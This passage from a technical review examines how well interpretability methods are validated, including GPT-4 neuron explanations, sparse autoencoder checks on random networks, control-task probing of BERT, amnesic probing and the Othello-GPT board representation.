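- The corpora contain very different kinds of text. A simple classifier could usually tell from the activations which corpus a sentence came from. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two corpora, every top-ten sentence from one activated the neuron more than any from the other, so some of the conflicting descriptions may apply to different parts of a neuron's range.
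- BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song strongly activates a neuron, other questions about songs probably will too, even if the neuron doesn't track songs in general.
- Annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

The team did find some signs of consistent meaning when they looked beyond the top ten sentences. They sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. In any one corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the token's frequency across the bands, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than expected by chance, but the tokens involved were mostly words like "can", "is" and "are", which would make much less interesting labels than "song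 titles".

### Explaining and scoring with GPT-4

Few researchers could check every neuron this carefully. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a much larger model, GPT-4, to explain them all. The procedure, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, has three steps:

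1. Explain. Researchers run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 sees the five excerpts that activate a neuron most, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. Simulate. Given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

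OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

Even a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. The excerpts used for scoring are new, which guards against explanations that fit the original excerpts by chance, but they come from the same corpus, and half of them are again chosen for their high activations. The same model also writes the explanation and interprets it. If this procedure were run on neuron 221 with only Quora questions, "questions about the meaning of songs" might well get a good score. Like accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' photograph task, the score mostly measures reliability.

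The score is especially poor at detecting explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is just "the word 'stop'". Every "stop" in the top excerpts follows one of those words, so the simulated activations are right. The randomly chosen excerpts could expose the mistake, but few of them will contain "stop".

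*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this problem. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but be explained as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers would be wrong. The score uses five top excerpts and five random ones, and only the random ones could contain "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

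Bills and colleagues also proposed a score based on the network's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which amounts to:

score = 1 − (change in output when simulated activations replace the real ones) / (change in output when the neuron's average replaces them)

This gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output, but it took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation. The method also doesn't test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect, because perfect predictions would score 1 whatever that effect was. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or help count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

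### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation.

Neurons activated on 64 per cent of the words and phrases that matched their explanations, but only 50 per cent of the text that activated them matched their explanations. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

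The team combined the two percentages into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect explanation. The average was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations were informative. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's scores. All 300 explanations had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are often weak. Still, GPT-4's scores would not have helped a researcher choose among the best-scoring explanations.

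The team then used activation patching to test whether the neurons affected the output in the way their explanations suggested. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons in three ways and patched the top share of each ranking:

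- Neurons ranked by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random neurons on most tasks. They did better on tasks about numbers.
- Neurons ranked by how selectively they activated on the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect.
- Random neurons had little effect until the researchers patched a large share of them.

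A neuron can respond to numbers without affecting how the network uses them, but this is a weak defense of the explanations, because the second ranking also relied on activations and did find influential neurons. Much of the useful information must have been lost when GPT-4 turned a few top excerpts into a phrase, although the second ranking had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves.

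Patching a single neuron never changed the model's answer in the expected way, so no individual explanation passed the causal test. Single neurons may still contribute to the answer in combination with hundreds of others.

Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of those in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" activates on "mozzarella", it isn't clear whether this supports or contradicts the explanation.

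### Networks with nothing learned

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs and automated explanation to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. If explanation scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for these networks than for trained ones.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, the trained network was compared with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. As a noise control, the trained network also received a new random embedding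 every time a token appeared, so it could not recognise a repeated token.

The team trained SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each. A language model explained each feature from its top-activating text. The team then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

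Across model sizes, features from the random networks scored close to those from the trained networks, and both scored far above the noise control, which was near chance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made no qualitative difference in the two models where the team tried it.

A random network can do this well because each token always has the same embedding, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word. In a random network, one feature activated on "small", and another activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company.

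Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the average explanation score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts, while in random networks it stayed low. Some features of trained networks also had both a wide spread and a good explanation score, which was rare in random networks.

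The experiment is a discriminant test because it separates two traits that usually occur together. A trained network's activations reflect both what it has learned and which words are in the text, while a random network has learned nothing, so its activations reflect only the text and the architecture. In the dog example, this corresponds to testing the method on animals that have snouts but are not dogs. The explanation score fails as a measure of learned concepts, but it still works as a measure of what activates a feature. If a feature in a random network activates on "small", that explanation is correct and should score well.

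Heap and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They argue that high average scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they don't rule out that SAEs do. They tested one family of models and one main explainer.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed during training. In another, training could move them only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature activates were random. The table compares these partly random SAEs with ordinary ones on three measures.

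| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the output through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second column shows that the three methods also agree when much of the SAE is random, so their agreement in the first column is not enough to confirm the features. Small gaps between the columns are hard to interpret, since Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that standard SAE measures vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

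However, these SAEs were only partly random. The network had learned concepts, and training could still fit the rest of the SAE to them. Where directions could move slightly, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting point. The result is therefore a serious warning about the measures, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing useful.

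### Several labels, near misses and outputs

Newer methods address particular weaknesses in this procedure. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a neuron has one meaning. Its system splits a first explanation into simple conditions, groups similar ones and writes a separate explanation for each group. It found about five concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in two smaller models. The count depends on how finely the system groups the conditions, so it does not show that a neuron really has five meanings. The system then revises each explanation repeatedly to raise its score, which added 0.05 to 0.10. But the score still depends only on activations, and a high score becomes less informative the more a system optimises for it.

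Other researchers look for inputs that an explanation wrongly includes. These false positives matter because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and an explanation covers all 100 but also 1 per cent of the rest. With those 999 extra tokens, only about 9 per cent of its predicted activations are right. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced feature activations in a network with values simulated from their explanations. Even after a correction that made the simulated values more realistic, the network did no better than it did with the whole layer's output set to zero. The paper attributes this to false positives and recommends writing explanations from pairs of very similar features.

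*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead tests explanations on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Because such a feature might respond only to words that often accompany reasoning, they insert those words into other text and have a language model search for further counterexamples. Like the photographs of pugs, these inputs distinguish the proposed concept from a specific alternative.

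Descriptions can also draw on evidence of a feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions from the tokens that a feature makes more or less likely. They used two tests to compare these with descriptions from top-activating text. In the input test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. In the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying random features, and a judge used the description to pick the feature's set.

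Each kind of description did better on the test that matched the evidence it was based on. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from top-activating text passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for one of the output-based methods. For one group of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2, descriptions from top-activating text passed the output test 49 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the output-based method. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced a score based on interventions and found that this score correlated negatively with several scores based on activating text.

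Despite these results, the two kinds of description may both be correct. For example, one feature activated on text about business competition and made words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The team compared both descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests. They judged 41 per cent of the pairs similar and 13 per cent unrelated. In the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two described complementary aspects of the feature.

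The output test has a shared evidence problem too. If a description comes from the tokens that a feature promotes, those tokens will probably appear in the text the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. Using random features as alternatives also makes the test easier. A judge could match "war" to the right text without being able to tell a war feature from one for violence or competition. Using the most similar features as alternatives would be a harder test of whether the description fits this feature in particular.

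## Part of speech in BERT: probing, neuron ranking and removal

Linguists have tagged large collections of text by hand, marking each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. Researchers therefore don't have to guess part-of-speech labels from a few sentences, as someone did with "questions about songs". They have used the tags to train probes, to rank BERT's neurons and to remove information from its activations.

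### What a probe can learn by itself

Probes predict parts of speech very accurately, but a probe is itself a trained model. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe may simply memorise the tag that usually goes with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so every "dog" might count as an adverb and every "ran" as a plural noun. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. (This is unrelated to the class selectivity of units in image classifiers.)

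They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model, with two probes: a linear one and a small neural network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine information across words were untrained.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
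| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the second, perhaps because the word's identity is easier to decode from it, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The untrained layers are within 0.3 points of the second layer on accuracy but 10.8 points behind it on selectivity.

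In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a control task compares two traits under one method. It tests only one rival explanation, that the probe memorises words. A highly selective probe could still rely on something else that accompanies the property, although Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to show that the activations encode the property itself. Low selectivity does not prove memorisation either, because it shows only that the probe could have memorised the words.

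The random tags have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the two tasks differ in structure as well as in meaning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe, since the activations supply the identity of the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how few bits are needed to send the tags to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

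Researchers can match the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes reasoning in two current language models and assigns random labels by position in the chain of reasoning instead of by word.

### Agreement among six rankings

A probe normally uses all 768 activations in one of BERT's layers, so its accuracy doesn't show which neurons carry the information. Several methods rank the neurons by their relevance to a tag. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six:

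- Probeless takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on words with the tag and on other words.
- IoU counts the neuron as active above a threshold, and compares the words that activate it with the words that have the tag.
- Lasso, Ridge and LCA each train a linear probe and rank neurons by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian builds up a set one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that most helps a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.

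The usual way to judge a ranking is to train a new classifier on its top neurons alone. Fan and colleagues showed that this can reveal little, because a classifier trained on random neurons can also score well. The classifier had to tell words with a tag from an equal number without it, so guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 with the top 30 neurons from four of the ranking methods.

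They turned to agreement instead, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and that agreement "may serve as a signal of correctness". For two sets of top neurons, A and B, they used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = (number of neurons in both A and B) / (number of neurons in A or B)

If two methods each list 30 neurons and share 24, the lists together contain 36 different neurons, so the overlap is 24/36, or 0.67. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over lists of 10 to 50 neurons. Where the overlap varied between layers, the table shows the highest reported value.

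| Methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and LCA | 66% |
| LCA and Lasso | 64% |
| Probeless and Lasso | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | At most 30% |
| Ridge and any other method | At most 29% |
| Random selection and any method | Under 3% |

LCA and Lasso are near relatives. Both train the same kind of classifier on the same words, and both add a penalty that keeps the weights small. If w stands for the weights, the three probing methods minimise:

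- Lasso: prediction error + λ₁ × sum of |w|
- Ridge: prediction error + λ₂ × sum of w²
- LCA: prediction error + λ₁ × sum of |w| + λ₂ × sum of w²

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) explain in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that Lasso's penalty sets most weights to zero and so favours a few specialised neurons, while Ridge's spreads weight over groups of neurons that vary together. LCA adds Ridge's penalty to Lasso's. Because LCA and Lasso are such similar methods, their overlap of 64 per cent is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. LCA and Ridge agree much less, so sharing a penalty does not guarantee agreement.

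The overlap between Probeless and LCA is more impressive because Probeless trains no classifier. But both methods use the same words, tags and activations, and both may favour neurons whose activations vary widely. Such neurons can easily show a large difference in averages, and a Lasso-style penalty favours them because even a small weight on them has a large effect.

Fan and colleagues warned that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method whose ranking differs. In a small example in their appendix, they scored Probeless and LCA by their agreement with 15 different subsets of the other four methods. LCA scored higher on only three subsets, all of which included Lasso. Compared with Lasso alone, LCA scored 0.52 and Probeless 0.45, but compared with Ridge alone, Probeless scored 0.27 and LCA 0.24.

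They hoped that including many different methods would prevent lobbies, and thought a good method was unlikely in practice to find entirely different neurons from the rest. Gaussian, a partial counterexample, agreed least with the other methods, which Fan and colleagues took as a reason to doubt it. But Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that for small sets of neurons, a linear classifier did better with Gaussian's choices than with its own. This may be because Gaussian adds a neuron only if it improves on those already chosen, whereas the other methods can list several neurons that carry the same information. This difference is useful, but it would lower Gaussian's consensus score.

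### The missing comparison between tags

Fan and colleagues report overlaps only between rankings for the same tag. They do not report how far one method's neurons for nouns overlap with another method's neurons for verbs. Without that comparison, an overlap of 66 per cent is evidence of convergent validity but not of discriminant validity.

In the invented example below, each method lists 30 neurons for each tag, and the agreement between the methods on nouns and on verbs is the same in both cases.

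| Lists compared | Case A: shared neurons | Case A: overlap | Case B: shared neurons | Case B: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless nouns, LCA nouns | 24 | 0.67 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Probeless verbs, LCA verbs | 24 | 0.67 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Probeless nouns, LCA verbs | 3 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.71 |

In case A, the methods agree on which neurons go with which tag. In case B, Probeless's noun neurons match LCA's verb neurons slightly better than they match LCA's noun neurons. The methods would then have found neurons that matter for both tags, or that merely vary a lot, so the label "noun neurons" would be unjustified. Comparing the results with random neurons would not reveal this problem, because both cases are far above 3 per cent.

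Some overlap between the neurons for different tags would be legitimate, because a neuron whose activation is high for nouns and low for verbs helps to identify both. Researchers should therefore also record whether each neuron's activation is high or low for a tag, and compare many pairs of tags.

Antverg and Belinkov come closest to supplying the missing numbers. They used Probeless to list the top 100 of 768 neurons for properties such as number, gender and tense in nine languages. Two lists would share about 13 neurons by chance. In a multilingual version of BERT, the lists for number in Spanish and in French shared 70, while some other pairs of lists shared fewer than 13. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, every pair shared at least as many as expected by chance, and usually more. Fan and colleagues also studied XLM-R, so case B is a realistic worry there. But Antverg and Belinkov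 compared lists only within one method at a time, and the comparison that matters is between different methods and different tags.

### Removing the tags

Sajjad and colleagues note that ranking methods like these find neurons that encode a concept but do not show whether the model's predictions depend on those neurons. Even perfect agreement among the six methods would not answer that question. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed it in *Amnesic Probing* by removing information about a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT then predicted words.

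To remove the part-of-speech information, they trained a linear probe to predict the tags, subtracted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common tag. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94 per cent accuracy, mainly because it could see the word it had to predict.

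| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
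| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The errors were also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. When the team hid the words from BERT and removed information about the 12 tags, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT often replaced function words with nouns and verbs, such as predicting "rotate" instead of "and".

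Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict the effect of removal. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is about −0.09, but this figure depends heavily on using raw accuracy. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, although always guessing the most common label would do nearly as well. If we subtract that baseline from each probe's accuracy, the correlation rises to 0.77. If we keep raw accuracy but count only the loss beyond what random removal causes, it is 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish any of these figures, and the data do not show that probe accuracy and the effect of removal are unrelated.

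The phrase boundaries are better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a probe can succeed on information in a layer even when removal suggests the model doesn't need it there. Probes found the boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. BERT may still need them in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers reduced accuracy when the words were hidden.

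### More precise ways to remove information

Removing a property this way took hundreds of directions, 585 for the 45 tags. With the words hidden, removing grammatical relations took 820 directions, more than the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did exactly as much damage.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and added two methods that remove only one direction per tag. Mean projection removes the difference between the average activations for words with the tag and for all other words. Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference. LEACE is proven to remove all the information that a linear probe could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each kind of removal, with its accuracy after random removal in brackets.

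| Removal method | 45 tags | 12 tags | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 8.7% (4.7%) |
| Mean projection | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 79.5% (94.0%) |
| LEACE | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |

The original result for the 45 tags did not reproduce. This time the repeated probes needed more directions, and removing the same number of random directions did more damage than removing the ones the probes found. But LEACE and mean projection both support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, because the matching random removals lower accuracy by almost nothing. They also show that most of the original loss came from removing information other than part of speech. With LEACE, removing the 45 tags lowers accuracy by about 23 points, compared with 82 in the first study, and removing the 12 tags lowers it by 4 points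 instead of 32.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the quality of such interventions directly. Their example was grammatical number. BERT should fill the blank in "the boy with the keys ___ the door" with "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular, and the plural "keys" is a distraction. After each intervention, they used separately trained probes to measure completeness and selectivity (in another sense of the word). Completeness is 1 if the intervention changed the number of the subject as intended, and selectivity is 1 if it left the number of the distracting noun alone. Measuring selectivity is a discriminant test, and the number of the distracting noun is a well-chosen rival to the number of the subject.

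Removal by repeated probes scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes to push a singular towards a plural instead of erasing number, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself may be the problem, because no English sentence has a subject without number. The checking probes had not been trained on activations with number erased, so they might have made confident predictions where no information remained. The low completeness score could therefore be partly due to errors by the checking probes.

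### Encoded and used

When a probe succeeds but removal has no effect, one of the measurements may have failed, or the two may measure different traits. Information is encoded in a layer if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and it is used if the model's output depends on it. The table lists the possible combinations.

| Probe | Removal, compared with random removal | Possible explanations |
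|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | More damage | The property is encoded and used, or removal also took something that accompanies it |
| Succeeds | No more damage | The property is encoded but unused at that layer, removal was incomplete, or the model has a backup |
| Fails | More damage | The probe missed the information, or removal took something else |
| Fails | No more damage | Neither method found evidence of the property |

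As with the imagined dog neuron, a successful probe and a harmless removal do not contradict each other. But a model must encode a property to use it, so a failed probe and a harmful removal would conflict. Amnesic probing is unlikely to produce this conflict because it removes only directions that its own probes have found.

Redundancy makes it hard to interpret a removal that has little effect. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers of BERT, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had largely recovered the information, so BERT might have been using it all along. Antverg and Belinkov found that they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer to zero without changing the output, whichever ranking they used to choose them. This does not show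 that each of those neurons is unused, because the remaining neurons may have been enough to produce the same output.

Antverg and Belinkov had more success when they shifted activations towards the average for a different value, for example from masculine to feminine. In Spanish, shifting 50 of Probeless's neurons in the second layer made 49 per cent of predictions wrong, and 37 per cent were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same number of neurons to zero made 1 per cent of predictions wrong, and none of those errors changed only the gender.

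They used this test to compare rankings. Gaussian had chosen the most informative small sets of neurons for probing but generally did worst here, while Probeless usually did best. They concluded that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. The contrast supports this, but the test favours Probeless. The size of each neuron's shift depends on the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so its top neurons tend to receive the largest shifts. Larger shifts could also explain why Probeless's neurons caused more errors unrelated to gender.

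The case for two traits would be stronger if each were measured by at least two methods across many properties, and if the measures of use agreed with one another more than with the probes. Mean projection and LEACE both measure use, and both give the largest loss for the 45 tags, then for grammatical relations, then for the 12 tags. But the two methods are closely related. Probe accuracy above the baseline also gives the same order, so across only these three properties, the measures of use agree with each other no better than they agree with the probes.

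## The board state in Othello-GPT: probing and intervention agree, and the interpretation changes

The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on any board, so if researchers change the colour of one disc inside the network, they can compare its output with a correct answer. Researchers can't calculate exactly what BERT should predict after they turn a noun into a verb inside it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model's only input was the list of squares played so far,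 without the rules, the board or the colours of the discs.

After training, the network's top-rated move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

### Probes and edits for black and white

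To find out whether the activations contained the board, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |
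| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |

As Hewitt and Liang showed with ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer can learn much of a task itself. But here the nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the random network, so it could not compute the board from just any activations that preserved the moves. The control does not rule out that the trained network represents something simpler than the colours, from which the nonlinear probe calculated them.

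The team then tested whether the network used the information. They chose one disc and adjusted the activations for the latest move until the nonlinear probe gave the opposite colour. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise restored information about the original board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's eight most likely moves and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

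Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that could occur in a game, and half used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The edits left an average of 0.12 errors on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. The network can't have learned which moves usually follow an impossible board, so the low error on those boards suggests that its later layers calculate legal moves from the state of the squares.

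The edits depended on the probe, so the two methods were not independent. Still, changing what a probe reads does not guarantee that later layers will respond correctly. Li and colleagues had good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. They also concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", but this turned out to be wrong.

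### One square over two moves

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs.

Suppose that the network has a direction for one square, with a value of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc on that square keeps its colour for two moves:

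| Player about to move | Value for a black disc | Value for a white disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

Over the two moves, black and white produce the same pair of values. A linear probe for colour therefore can't distinguish them using this direction alone, but a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would be right every time.

It doesn't help to tell the linear probe whose turn it is. Let m be the value in the table, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A linear probe computes am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers, and we want the result to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For a black disc, this requires:

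a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. For a white disc, it requires:

−a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. The colour is m × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate this product, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggests that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did so.

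This also explains why the linear probes did only moderately badly. About 53 per cent of squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the discs at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The best linear probes for black and white scored 79.6 per cent in the first study and 75.0 per cent in the second. They had probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about colour.

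With the new labels, the linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time. The edits also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer instead of searching for activations that would satisfy a nonlinear probe.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Errors after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% | 0.12, using the nonlinear probe |
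| Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | – | 0.10, using the linear probe |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found almost the same contrast. Their linear probes reached 75.8 per cent accuracy for the old labels and 99.5 per cent for the new ones. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, with nearly perfect results.

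### Why agreement did not reveal the mistake

The two sets of edits worked about equally well because, at any one move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. Both lead to the same legal moves. The edits therefore supported the claim that the network uses the board, but they could not show whether it represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

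To separate the two descriptions, researchers have to compare positions where black is about to move with positions where white is. Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions where the same player was about to move. The probe was nearly perfect on those positions, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if its answers were reversed. If the probe had found a direction for black, it would have worked on those turns without the reversal.

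Other evidence for the new labels comes from attention heads rather than a probe. Some heads attend only to every other move, and so only to moves by one player. Nanda first suspected the pattern after noticing neurons that activated on alternate moves.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two sets of labels are rival traits, and the linear probe is a method that can discriminate between them. A sufficiently powerful probe can't, because it can use whose turn it is to convert one set of labels into the other. Restricting the probe to linear functions is reasonable because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they have easy access to whatever a linear probe can read. But this argument concerns what would be convenient for the network to use, not what it does use. Nanda and colleagues do not report edits based on a linear probe for black and white, which would have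 tested the old labels more directly.

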